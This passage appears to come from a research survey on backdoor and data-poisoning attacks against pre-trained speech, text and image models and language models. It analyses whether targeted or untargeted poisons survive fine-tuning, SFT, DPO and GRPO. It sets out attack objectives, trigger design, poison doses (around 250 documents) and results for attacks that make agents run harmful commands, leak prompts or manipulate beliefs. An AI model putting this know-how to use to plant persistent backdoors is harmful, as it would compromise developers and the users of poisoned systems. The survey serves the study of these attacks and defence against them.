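L_back is the cosine distance between the representation of triggered speech and a fixed vector of ones. L_benign is HuBERT's pre-training loss for predicting which cluster a hidden piece of audio belongs to. The original clusters may not be public, so the attacker makes new ones by grouping the clean model's representations. The weight κ is 1,000. Yun and colleagues used about 115 hours of speech, none of it from HuBERT's pre-training data. With half as much speech, the word error rate on triggered speech was still 81.6%, but with a quarter it fell to 25.4%.

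Victims read such a model in two common ways. Some train their new layers on the last layer's representation, h₁₂. Others use a weighted sum of all the layers,

h = Σ w_i h_i

and learn the weights w_i along with the task. An attacker who fixes only h₁₂ defeats the first method but leaves the earlier layers intact for the second. If the attacker fixes an intermediate layer, the layers above it receive the fixed vector as their input, so the damage spreads upwards and affects both methods.

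Yun and colleagues poisoned separate copies of HuBERT at different layers and trained models for nine tasks. The table shows six of these tasks, using audio with a siren in the background.

| Task | Measure | Clean model | Poisoned at layer 12 | Poisoned at layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | word error rate | 14.4 | 96.2 | 98.4 |
| Phoneme recognition | phoneme error rate | 8.2 | 99.0 | 99.8 |
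| Keyword spotting | accuracy | 93.3 | 75.1 | 28.0 |
| Emotion recognition | accuracy | 61.2 | 63.1 | 34.7 |
| Speaker identification | accuracy | 79.1 | 74.3 | 0.7 |
| Speaker verification | equal error rate | 6.1 | 7.3 | 31.3 |

(The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.)

The poison at layer 12 ruined transcription but had little effect on tasks about who was speaking or how they felt. The same kind of poison at layer 4 damaged all nine tasks. Performance without the siren mostly stayed close to normal, with the largest drop in speaker identification, where accuracy fell from 81.9% to 76.9%.

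The results don't change smoothly from layer to layer, though. With the siren present, the word error rate was 98.2% for a poison at layer 2, 14.0% at layer 3 and 98.4% at layer 4. A failed training run seems at least as likely to explain the layer 3 result as some special property of that layer, and several runs per layer would settle it. The layer 2 poison also reduced speaker identification accuracy to 34.9% with the siren and 32.8% without it, so the model was damaged on that task whether or not the siren was present.

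Emotion recognition has four classes and keyword spotting has ten, so a model that always gave the same label would score 25% and 10% if the classes were equally common. The poisoned model scored somewhat higher, at 34.7% and 28.0%, so it still captured some information about the audio.

An attack that works on text encoders doesn't automatically carry over to another kind of model. Yun and colleagues adapted POR to speech. After a search for the best layer and loss weights, the attack produced a word error rate of 59.4% on triggered speech and raised the rate on clean speech from 11.4% to 14.2%.

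Only part of this experiment tests fine-tuning. Yun and colleagues point out that developers don't usually retrain the whole model for tasks other than speech recognition, so most of the results concern new layers trained on top of the poisoned ones. For speech recognition, they compared their normal setting (25,000 updates on 10 hours of labelled speech) with 80,000 larger updates on up to 100 hours. With 80 hours or more, the word error rate on triggered speech fell below 20%. Poisoning with twice as much audio helped the attack survive fine-tuning on up to 60 hours, but not much beyond that.

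### What knowledge of the task adds

A task-aware attacker can decide what the wrong output will be. In TrojanLM, Xinyang Zhang and colleagues describe the goal with a function φ that scores an output between 0 and 1. For a filter that detects toxic comments, φ might be 1 when the label is "non-toxic". For a model that completes text, it might measure how abusive the completion is. If f is the poisoned language model and g the part that the victim adds, the attacker wants φ(g(f(x))) to be high for an input x with a trigger. For a clean input, the attacker wants

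g(f(x)) = g(f₀(x))

where f₀ is the original language model.

A TrojanLM attacker takes examples from the victim's task, inserts a sentence containing the trigger into each, and pairs each example with the desired output. The attacker then trains the poisoned model with a surrogate for g, because the victim's own g does not exist yet. This training can place the triggered representation where a model for the task is likely to assign the label the attacker wants, whereas POR has to leave that label to chance. The number of classes therefore matters much less than it does for POR, which depends on six random draws.

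Xinyang Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the design of g, or whether the victim will fine-tune all of the system or only part of it. The attacker can use data from a similar task, or synthetic data, in place of the 2.5% sample.

Knowing the task also helps the attacker choose a trigger that will appear in its inputs. In text completion, the user writes the prompt and the attacker may have no control over it, so a rare token that no user would type would never take effect. TrojanLM therefore uses combinations of ordinary words, such as two words that must both be present. The attacker could include the name of a person whom the output should insult, but an attacker who doesn't know the task has no such output to aim for.

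Fendley and colleagues think it reasonable to expect attackers to know something about common downstream tasks. Attackers can also influence which task their model is used for. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the attacker uploads a poisoned model and claims it is optimised for spam detection, so the people who download it are likely to be building spam filters. Wei and colleagues offer this as an example of an attacker who knows nothing about the downstream task.

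## Do untargeted poisons outlast targeted ones in fine-tuned classifiers?

The main reason to expect untargeted poisons to outlast targeted ones is that an untargeted attack still succeeds when fine-tuning replaces one wrong label with another. This advantage can be quantified.

Take only the triggered inputs whose true label isn't the attacker's choice. After fine-tuning, a share s of them still gets the chosen label. Of the rest, a share c gets the correct label. Then

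targeted success rate = s

untargeted success rate = s + (1 − s)(1 − c)

With two classes, an input that no longer gets the chosen label must get the correct one, so c = 1 and the two rates are equal. With more classes, the untargeted rate depends on c. The table shows a poison that has faded to s = 0.3.

| Classes | Targeted rate | Untargeted rate if the rest scatter evenly over the other labels | Untargeted rate if 95% of the rest get the correct label |
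|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 65% | 33.5% |
| 10 | 30% | 92.2% | 33.5% |
| 100 | 30% | 99.3% | 33.5% |

Scattering is plausible for a poison like BadPre, which leaves the model with little information about the text. The last column is more plausible for a poison that fine-tuning has erased, since the classifier then handles a triggered input like any other. Many classes make a large untargeted advantage possible, but it appears only if fine-tuning breaks the trigger's link to the chosen label without restoring the right answer.

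Wu and Zhang observed that training a model to give triggered images one chosen label keeps raising that label's score, which makes the model overconfident about those images. This may help targeted poisons persist, because fine-tuning would have to close a larger score gap before the label changed. A targeted poison has to move inputs into a smaller region, but it may push them deeper into it. Wu and Zhang didn't test whether overconfidence slows forgetting, so this is only a reason to doubt that counting wrong labels is enough to answer the question.

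### One model, two scores

Du and colleagues' experiments with POR and UOR show how much the scoring rule alone matters. They fine-tuned a BERT model poisoned with POR-1 to predict the star rating of Yelp reviews, a five-class task. On average, each of the six triggers sent 99.63% of the reviews to that trigger's label. But the success rate per label was only 20.00%, or one label in five, so all six triggers must have led to the same rating.

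All six triggers led to the same one of the five ratings. An attacker who wanted any wrong rating could have used any of them and succeeded about 80% of the time if the five ratings were equally common, but one who wanted any of the other four ratings would have failed every time. Both figures come from the same fine-tuned models, so a difference in persistence can't explain the gap. On two-label film reviews, where POR-2's triggers reached both labels, its two scores were 99.69% and 100%.

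A clean model can also have a high attack success rate. In hate-speech detection, a clean BERT reached 76.35% per trigger, compared with 1.76% for spam detection on the Enron emails. Du and colleagues assign each trigger the label it produces most often. For hate speech this was probably "not hateful", which the clean classifier seems to have given to most hateful posts anyway. POR-1 reached 100% on the same task, but only about 24 points of that can be attributed to the poison.

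### RIPPLe: planning for the first step

The targeted attack RIPPLe comes from Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. They start from what the attacker really wants, which is a low poisoning loss after the victim has fine-tuned the model:

θ_P = arg min L_P(FT(θ))

FT stands for the victim's whole fine-tuning process. Solving this exactly would mean working out the result of fine-tuning for every set of weights the attacker considers, so RIPPLe minimises a simpler quantity:

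L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P(θ)·∇L_FT(θ))

The second term is a penalty based on the inner product of the two gradients, which is negative when the first step of fine-tuning would weaken the poison. An inner product of −3, for example, gives a penalty of 3λ. The penalty is zero if the step would strengthen the poison or leave it unchanged, so training favours weights at which this is the case.

In a variant called RIPPLES, the attacker also replaces the trigger word's embedding before poisoning the model, using the average embedding of ten words typical of the target class, such as words of praise. Kurita and colleagues expect fine-tuning to change this embedding very little, because the trigger is rare.

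They tested BERT on sentiment, toxicity and spam detection. The attacker has either the victim's own dataset (full knowledge) or a dataset for a similar task, which the attacker uses to estimate ∇L_FT (partial knowledge). The baseline, which they call BadNet, is ordinary poisoning with no penalty. The table gives selected label flip rates after fine-tuning, in per cent. At the higher learning rate, the victim also used smaller batches.

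| Victim's data | Attacker's data | Learning rate | Clean model | Ordinary poisoning | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 0.00002 | 4.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.00002 | 4.2 | 14.5 | 99.8 | 100 |
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 0.00005 | 6.3 | 39.5 | 50.5 | 63.1 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.00005 | 6.3 | 10.3 | 29.6 | 52.8 |
| SST-2 | Amazon | 0.00005 | 6.3 | 14.7 | 10.3 | 55.8 |
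| OffensEval | OffensEval | 0.00002 | 7.3 | 99.2 | 100 | 100 |
| OffensEval | Jigsaw | 0.00002 | 7.3 | 74.2 | 80.4 | 96.7 |
| Enron | Enron | 0.00002 | 0.4 | 97.1 | 0.4 | 57.8 |
| Enron | Ling-Spam | 0.00002 | 0.4 | 97.3 | 24.5 | 60.5 |

Attackers with only partial knowledge often succeeded. At the lower learning rate, an attacker with Yelp or Amazon reviews reached 100% on SST-2 with all three methods, and the penalty made a difference only for the attacker with IMDB reviews.

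Ordinary poisoning's better flip rate on Enron is misleading, because the filter it produced was useless. Its macro F1 on clean mail was 41.0, against 99.0 for a clean model, and a filter that labeled every message "not spam" would have a flip rate of 100% without any trigger. RIPPLe kept the filter accurate when the attacker had the Enron data, but its trigger had no effect. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam is hard to disguise because it contains such strong signals, like repeated offers of drugs and easy money.

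At the higher learning rate, the penalty alone was unreliable, and did worse than ordinary poisoning when the attacker had Amazon or Yelp reviews. RIPPLES kept a flip rate of 50% or above in every case. The embedding replacement explains some of this advantage. Combined with ordinary poisoning, it gave a flip rate of 57.2% with Amazon reviews, slightly more than RIPPLES, but only 29.0% with IMDB reviews, where RIPPLES reached 52.8%. The higher learning rate caused most of the drop in flip rate. Raising it alone cut the flip rate of RIPPLES from 100% to 65.0%, while shrinking the batches alone left it at 99.7%.

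All three tasks have two labels, so the flipped label is the only possible wrong one. At the lower learning rate, the targeted poison flips the labels of 100% of film reviews, so an untargeted one could not do better. An untargeted poison could have done better at the higher rate, but Kurita and colleagues didn't test one.

### When the victim changes the task

Du and colleagues compared targeted, task-aware poisons with their own task-blind attack, UOR. They planted several targeted poisons in BERT using SST-2 and then fine-tuned the models on other tasks. Most of the poisons transferred badly, even to IMDB, which, like SST-2, contains film reviews. Only layerwise weight poisoning transferred effectively, but it had a lower success rate than UOR.

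The attacker's knowledge of the task changed along with the goal, so the apparent advantage of untargeted attacks may not come from leaving the label open. UOR never ties its triggers to a task, whereas the targeted poisons were trained for SST-2 specifically. The direction of transfer between datasets probably matters too. RIPPLe transferred from long IMDB reviews to short SST-2 sentences with almost no loss, while Du and colleagues tested the opposite direction. Layerwise poisoning also did much better from IMDB to SST-2 than the other way round in its original experiments.

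### TransTroj: hiding among the right answers

Hao Wang and colleagues point out in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* that a model may forget rare triggers during fine-tuning. These triggers are supposed to last because fine-tuning never trains against them, but it never reinforces them either. In the researchers' attack, TransTroj, training on the victim's own data helps preserve the poison.

TransTroj targets image models. The attacker picks a class, such as sunflowers, and downloads ten pictures of it. Averaging the pre-trained model's representations of these pictures gives a reference vector r. The attack then has two stages. The first adjusts the trigger, a faint pattern over the whole image, so that the clean model F already gives triggered images representations similar to r. It maximises

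average of d(F(x ⊕ t), r)

where x ⊕ t is image x with trigger t added, and d measures similarity. The second stage changes the model itself. Writing F̃ for the poisoned model, it maximises

average of d(F̃(x ⊕ t), r) + λ × average of d(F̃(x), F(x))

The first term brings triggered images still closer to the sunflowers, and the second keeps clean images where they were. (The published losses for this stage lack a minus sign, evidently by mistake.)

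When the victim later fine-tunes the model on data that includes sunflowers, this trains the model to recognise them. If triggered images have nearly the same representation as real sunflowers, the same training keeps the model labelling the triggered images "sunflower". The gradients from the clean task should then reinforce the poison instead of conflicting with it. An untargeted poison can't easily get this protection, because there is no class of genuine examples for its triggered images to resemble.

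The attacker doesn't need the victim's dataset. But although Wang and colleagues call the attack task-agnostic, it works only if the victim's task includes the class the attacker chose, which POR and NeuBA don't require.

They compared TransTroj with NeuBA and with BadEncoder, another targeted attack that ties a trigger to reference images. After 20 passes of fine-tuning on each of six image datasets, they measured how often triggered images received the target label. The table gives the average success rate over the six datasets, in per cent, with the range in brackets.

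| Pre-trained model | BadEncoder | NeuBA | TransTroj |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.0 (1.0 to 81.3) | 7.2 (2.9 to 13.7) | 99.5 (98.7 to 100) |
| VGG-11 | 31.1 (3.8 to 75.1) | 55.5 (48.7 to 63.9) | 96.3 (91.5 to 100) |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.4) | 69.0 (56.3 to 82.0) | 99.9 (99.4 to 100) |

TransTroj's success rate also changed little during fine-tuning. Its largest drop was on Caltech 101, a set of object pictures, from 99.71% after the first pass to 98.68% after the twentieth. On the larger Caltech 256, NeuBA's success rate fell from 97.33% after two passes to 46.32% after twelve.

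These results show that a targeted poison can survive long fine-tuning on tasks with many classes, where untargeted poisons should have the greatest advantage, but not that targeted poisons survive better in general. BadEncoder is also targeted, and on ViT it failed almost completely while NeuBA still reached 69%. The results of the two targeted attacks differ far more than the choice between a targeted and an untargeted goal could explain.

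Wang and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, but it was uneven because the clean networks they used as a baseline for NeuBA were weaker than those for the other two attacks. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, for example, the clean ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 60.43% for NeuBA and 88.09% for the other two. This may be because NeuBA's developers had poisoned their image models on small, 64-by-64-pixel pictures. Wang and colleagues also had to extend NeuBA from two classes to many.

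The scoring also matters because, under a targeted score, the attack fails if fine-tuning moves NeuBA's trigger from one wrong label to another. When NeuBA's success rate fell by 51 points on Caltech 256, the images may have returned to their correct classes or moved to other wrong ones. Wang and colleagues don't report the misclassification rate, which would distinguish the two.

The TransTroj paper's test of different triggers suggests that much of the attack's advantage comes from the first stage. The paper replaced the optimised trigger with a plain patch and changed nothing else, using "sunflower" as the target and ResNet-18 as the model.

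| Dataset | TransTroj, optimised trigger | TransTroj, patch | NeuBA, patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 68.84% | 4.62% |
| Caltech 101 | 98.68% | 10.94% | 9.85% |
| Caltech 256 | 98.79% | 6.29% | 2.92% |

With a patch, TransTroj did barely better than NeuBA on two of the three datasets, although the two attacks used patches of different sizes and started from different networks. TransTroj's success rate on Caltech 256 fell by more than 92 points with the patch, even though the goal, target class and poisoning loss stayed the same.

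Some of the effect may not come from poisoning. The first stage finds a trigger that makes ordinary images resemble sunflowers to the clean model, before its weights are altered. That trigger might also fool a classifier fine-tuned from the clean model. Wang and colleagues describe this similarity as independent of the backdoor and unaffected by fine-tuning, but they don't report how often the optimised trigger fools an unpoisoned classifier. Without that control, we can't tell how much of TransTroj's 99% comes from the poison surviving fine-tuning and how much from the trigger working as an ordinary adversarial attack.

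### Outsiders test BadPre and NeuBA

Most of the evidence for these attacks comes from the people who designed them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested two of them independently in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, a paper about detecting poisoned inputs. They took the poisoned BERT models that the BadPre and NeuBA developers had released and fine-tuned them on film reviews. Then they tried each built-in trigger to find one that reliably produced a particular label.

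| Fine-tuned on | Attack | Label the trigger produced | Success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | NeuBA | positive | 100% | 91.32% |
| SST-2 | BadPre | negative | 95.60% | 91.76% |
| IMDB | NeuBA | positive | 96.07% | 93.12% |
| IMDB | BadPre | none reliably | not reported | not reported |

BadPre's attacker did not choose a target label, but one of the triggers made the fine-tuned model classify almost every input containing it as negative. After querying the fine-tuned model to see which label each trigger produces, an attacker can therefore use BadPre, like POR and NeuBA, as a targeted poison if one of those labels is the one they want.

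This also helps to explain BadPre's original accuracy of 51.26% on SST-2 with triggers, which could have meant random guessing. If a trigger turns 95.6% of positive reviews negative and leaves the negative ones alone, accuracy on an evenly balanced test set is

0.5 × 0.044 + 0.5 × 1 = 52.2%

which is very close. The same behaviour therefore has a targeted success rate of 95.6% and an untargeted one of 47.8%, assuming that the targeted rate covers only reviews that weren't already negative. The untargeted score is lower because it includes the negative reviews, which the model gets right by accident. So the "easier" criterion can even make a poison look weaker, depending on which inputs it covers.

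Sishuo Chen and colleagues left BadPre out of their IMDB experiments because none of its triggers had a high success rate there, although NeuBA still worked. They don't say how low BadPre's rates were. In their data, IMDB reviews are about twelve times as long as SST-2 sentences, and the fine-tuning set is about three times as large. The longer text could have diluted the triggers, or the model could have forgotten them during fine-tuning.

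Sishuo Chen and colleagues also tested targeted attacks in which the attacker poisoned a model using IMDB or Yelp reviews and a victim then fine-tuned it on SST-2. RIPPLES, layerwise poisoning and three others kept success rates between 98.94% and 100%. On this dataset, the targeted poisons did at least as well as the best BadPre trigger. However, these attackers knew the task was sentiment analysis, and the study included only attacks that worked, because its purpose was to test a detector.

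One excluded attack, ordinary poisoning with rare words, didn't have a high success rate after further fine-tuning, but the same method with a whole sentence as the trigger had a rate of 100%. Both versions were targeted, so targeting can't explain the difference.

### Why NeuBA against BadNet doesn't test persistence

Zhang and colleagues compared NeuBA with BadNet, a targeted attack, on the same victim models and tasks. With BERT, BadNet succeeded 100% of the time for both labels in all three language tasks, while NeuBA sometimes fell short. With the image model VGGNet, BadNet succeeded 81.3% to 91.9% of the time, compared with 100% for NeuBA. These results could be read as showing that targeted poisons last longer in BERT and untargeted ones last longer in VGGNet.

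But in this experiment, BadNet's attacker put triggered examples with the chosen label into the fine-tuning data, and no clean training followed. NeuBA's attacker poisoned the model beforehand, so fine-tuning on clean data could weaken the poison. BadNet's number therefore measures how well fine-tuning implants a poison, while NeuBA's measures how much of an existing poison remains afterward.

BadNet's clean performance was often lower as well. On toxicity detection with BERT, its macro F1 was 77.9, while NeuBA matched the clean model's 80.7. Zhang and colleagues infer from this that victims would find NeuBA harder to notice. They may be right, but clean performance doesn't measure how long either poison lasts.

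The name "BadNet" adds to the confusion because Kurita and colleagues use it for weights that the attacker poisoned before the victim fine-tuned them on clean data. Their BadNet figures therefore do measure persistence. For a fair comparison with NeuBA, Zhang and colleagues would have had to fine-tune their BadNet model a second time, without poisoned examples.

### Changing only the goal

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have isolated whether a poison's goal, targeted or untargeted, affects how well it persists in a fine-tuned classifier. An experimenter would have to poison two copies of one model with the same trigger and the same amount of poison, aiming for one fixed label in the first copy and any wrong label in the second, then fine-tune and score both in the same way. Recent experiments have controlled many of these conditions, but they varied something other than the goal.

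The best-controlled study is *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025). It compares three ways of poisoning the training data of small language models, using the same proportion of poisoned data, trigger length and number of training steps for each. All three are targeted, since they aim at the same fixed refusal. After another round of fine-tuning on clean data, the success rate of plain BadNet fell to 0% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and below 5% in LLaMA3.2-1B, while a method that optimised the trigger remained effective. Here too, two poisons with the same goal differed greatly in how well they survived fine-tuning.

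*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) varies the trigger, the design of the poisoned text and the size of the model. In a four-billion-parameter model, after the first stage of fine-tuning, one poison design worked at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of tasks with an ordinary trigger string, but on only 13.1% with a rare one. The attacker's goal again stayed the same, and the early BERT experiments would suggest the opposite about rare triggers.

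*TrojanZoo* (2020), a benchmark of attacks on image classifiers, had already found differences of this kind between targeted attacks when it compared partial fine-tuning with fine-tuning of the whole model. The success rate of one attack dropped by 62.5% when the victim tuned the whole model. Two others were less sensitive, which *TrojanZoo* attributes to how those attacks optimise the poison.

BadBone comes closest to changing only the attacker's goal. Its untargeted version held up worse than its targeted one when the victim's photos came from a different dataset. But the victim learned a prompt without changing the poisoned weights, so the comparison doesn't show how either version would hold up under fine-tuning.

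## Do these poisons survive the training that turns a language model into an assistant?

Unlike a spam filter, which picks from a few labels, an assistant writes whole answers, and its developers put it through several more rounds of training before anyone uses it. In language models of up to 7 billion parameters, a poison that makes the model write gibberish survived the first two of these rounds very well. Results for targeted poisons range from near-complete survival to near-complete removal. Researchers seem to have tested only targeted poisons against reinforcement learning so far.

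### How developers train an assistant

A freshly pre-trained model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, describe the usual remedies. The first is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Developers collect instructions x with good responses y, and minimise

−log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole response.

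Developers then often train on preferences. Each example has an instruction and two responses, of which people preferred one (y⁺) to the other (y⁻). Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, maximises

log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_SFT(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_SFT(y⁻ | x)] )

Here π_SFT is the model after SFT, σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor. At the start π equals π_SFT, so both fractions are 1 and the expression inside σ is 0. That expression rises as the preferred response becomes more likely than it was after SFT and the rejected one becomes less likely.

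In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and learns from a score r. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, maximises

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_SFT)

The score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict people's preferences. The KL term penalizes the model for moving far from π_SFT. Another method, GRPO, often bases rewards on results that a program can check, such as whether a piece of code fixes a bug.

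As with classifiers, removing the poison doesn't directly improve the score if the attacker can't tamper with the data for these stages. Training compares the model with π_SFT only on ordinary prompts, so that comparison doesn't directly preserve the poison either.

### Gibberish as a wrong answer

An untargeted attack on a spam filter succeeds when the filter gives a wrong answer, but a request for a poem about autumn has many acceptable answers. Researchers have therefore used a narrower goal for language models, called denial of service, in which a trigger makes the model write gibberish.

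In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Yiming Zhang and colleagues identify gibberish by its perplexity under a separate model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For a response of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(token i | earlier text) )

If the separate model gave every token a probability of 0.25, the perplexity would be 4. Yiming Zhang and colleagues count a response as gibberish when its perplexity exceeds 100, which means the geometric mean of its token probabilities is below 1%.

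Under this measure, any incoherent output counts as a success, whichever characters it contains, but some wrong answers don't. If the trigger made a model fluently state that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the perplexity would be low and the attack would count as a failure. The same would usually happen if the model repeated one word for a whole page, because the repetition soon becomes easy to predict.

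The training is also less open-ended than the scoring. In each poisoned document, a user types the trigger and an assistant replies with a fresh string of random characters. As with BadPre's random words, the model can learn only the overall distribution of characters. The attacker therefore trains the model towards one recognisable kind of output without specifying the exact text. In that respect, denial of service is closer to POR, which maps all triggered texts to one chosen vector, than to a poison that pushes outputs in any direction.

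### Four goals in models trained from scratch

Yiming Zhang and colleagues pre-trained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, using the design and code of OLMo, an open language model. They trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of a full OLMo training run. In the main experiments, 0.1% of the tokens, or about 100 million, were poison. The poison imitated conversations in the formats of five other models, because the researchers assumed the attacker wouldn't know which format the developer would use.

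Each model then went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on clean data from two collections, one chosen for helpfulness and the other for safety, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO) on the same collections. A poison counted as persistent if it still had a measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model. By this standard, the poisons for three of the four goals persisted.

| Goal | Measure | Result after SFT and DPO |
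|---|---|---|
| Denial of service: write gibberish | share of responses with perplexity above 100 | up to 100% |
| Context extraction: repeat the prompt | largest share of the prompt leaked in ten responses | leaked more than a clean model given a handwritten extraction request, except at the smallest size |
| Belief manipulation: prefer a chosen product or a false fact | rise in the share of comparisons where the chosen answer is the more probable | a consistent rise, on a chart whose scale ends at 25 percentage points |
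| Jailbreaking: comply with harmful requests | share of responses that a safety classifier marks as unsafe | no consistent difference from a clean model |

Without the trigger, text from the denial-of-service models had the same perplexity as text from clean models. Belief manipulation has no trigger, so it affects anyone who asks about the chosen product or fact.

Yiming Zhang and colleagues give sample outputs but no success rates for models before SFT, because the attacks target conversations, which a pre-trained model doesn't yet hold reliably. In the samples, a 7-billion-parameter model repeated a 50-token prompt exactly and recommended the attacker's chosen printer brand. This confirms that the poisons were present, but it can't show how much of each poison post-training removed.

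The four results show that jailbreaking failed, but they don't support a ranking of the other three attacks, because they were measured differently. A gibberish rate of 100% means that every response was useless. The belief test doesn't require the model to write anything and only compares the probabilities of two prepared responses. A rise of 20 points on that test would mean that the attacker's chosen answer had become the more probable one in an additional 20% of comparisons. Context extraction gets ten attempts per prompt. If a model leaked a whole prompt in 20% of attempts, independently, it would do so at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time.

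Yiming Zhang and colleagues tested smaller doses, down to 0.0001%, only for denial of service, which they considered their most potent attack. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and still clearly persisted at 0.001%, or roughly a million tokens. Because they didn't test smaller doses for the other attacks, we can't rank the attacks by minimum dose either.

### Why the jailbreak result says little about persistence

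In the first version of the paper, Yiming Zhang and colleagues concluded that ordinary safety training had overwritten the jailbreak. The version published at ICLR in 2025 instead explains that the poisoned models couldn't reliably produce the jailbreak even before safety training, because it required a coherent answer to a harmful request. The result is therefore not evidence that post-training removes a jailbreak the model has learned properly.

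However, the trigger often made the jailbreak models incoherent. In one example, a clean model declined to explain how to persuade a doctor to prescribe opioids illegally, while the poisoned model responded with a jumble of half-sentences. That response would be useless to an attacker who wanted instructions but would count as a success for one who would accept any bad answer. Yiming Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the models became incoherent, so the jailbreak poison has no untargeted success rate that can be compared with its targeted one.

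Denial of service may look robust because gibberish requires no skill, whereas the other goals require the model to copy a prompt, compare two products or write a coherent harmful answer. This difference has little to do with forgetting. Preference training may also oppose some goals more directly than others. The safety data contains many harmful requests with acceptable responses, so it directly trains the model against jailbreaking, but there is no particular reason for the rejected responses to include random strings.

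### Implanting a poison with 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, investigated how much text an attacker needs to implant the gibberish poison. They pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. In each run, the researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They used three random seeds per setting, for a total of 72 models.

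Souly and colleagues measured the average rise in perplexity when they added the trigger to 300 test prompts. They counted a rise above 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, every model's perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training, but 100 documents weren't enough for a successful attack.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model (600 million parameters) and 0.00016% for the largest. The smallest model still showed the weakest effect, according to a summary of the study by Anthropic, the AI company that ran it with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Perplexity rose by about 240 in that model and by roughly 400 or more in the others, which suggests that the percentage of poisoned data was not the main factor. With 500 documents, the results for all four model sizes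 were similar.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they put a different poison into fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples determined the success rate, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that public discussion pages make this feasible at scale. It also presents a method for estimating whether planted text will remain after developers crawl the web and filter the results.

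### What happened when clean training continued

Souly and colleagues tested the models in their 250-document result without fine-tuning them, so the result concerns whether the poison can be implanted rather than whether it survives fine-tuning. They chose gibberish as the attack's output partly because it can be detected in a pre-trained model that hasn't yet been taught to follow instructions.

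To study persistence, the researchers used another poison, which made a model switch from English to German. They took a half-trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pre-training with poisoned text until the trigger worked almost every time. They then trained it on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the success rate fell slowly.

The attack's success rate fell at different speeds depending on how the poison had been mixed into the data, although every mixture had reached nearly the same rate beforehand. One mixture's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which kind lasts longest. Their results do show that poisons with similar success rates when first implanted can fade at different speeds, so the 250-document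 figure can't be taken as the number needed for a lasting poison.

They write that they did not assess whether their backdoors would persist through realistic post-training and that earlier findings on this are inconclusive. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* still cites their study as evidence that poisons survive SFT and DPO.

The doses in the two gibberish studies weakly suggest that post-training does not remove most of the poison. If it did, a poison would probably need a much larger dose to persist than to be implanted. Souly and colleagues found that the dose needed for implanting was between 100 and 250 documents, or about 170,000 to 420,000 tokens, and the poison of Yiming Zhang and colleagues clearly survived post-training at a million tokens. The evidence is weak because the two teams used different models and different poisoned documents. A direct test would put Souly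 and colleagues' models trained on 250 poisoned documents through SFT and DPO.

### A third stage of training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* follows a targeted poison through a longer training process. The poison is meant to make an agent run one specific harmful command when a trigger appears. Models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were pretrained from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison, and then went through SFT, DPO and GRPO on clean data.

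After pre-training, the success rate was low because the models had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. SFT, the first stage of clean training, taught them this format, and the backdoor began to work. Any measure of forgetting therefore has to start after SFT. The later stages changed the success rate little. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the more effective poison design, the success rate with an ordinary trigger was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO, and 92.7% after GRPO. With a rare trigger, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8%, and 10.5%.

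Because one success in 32 attempts is enough, these rates are higher than single-attempt rates would be. If every prompt had the same chance p of success on each attempt, then

1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927

and p would be about 7.9%. For the rare trigger, p would be about 0.35%. The true averages may be higher, because some prompts are probably easier for the attacker than others. An attacker whose trigger reaches many users may need only one success, so counting 32 attempts is reasonable, but nobody should compare 92.7% with a rate from single attempts.

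Larger models were more vulnerable. With the ordinary trigger, the success rate after GRPO rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The way the documents expressed the poison mattered even more. Documents that stated the rule in prose led to the 92.7%, while documents that imitated a conversation led to only 3.2%. The success rate before SFT was low for both, so the experiment can't show whether the model forgot a poison or never learned it well.

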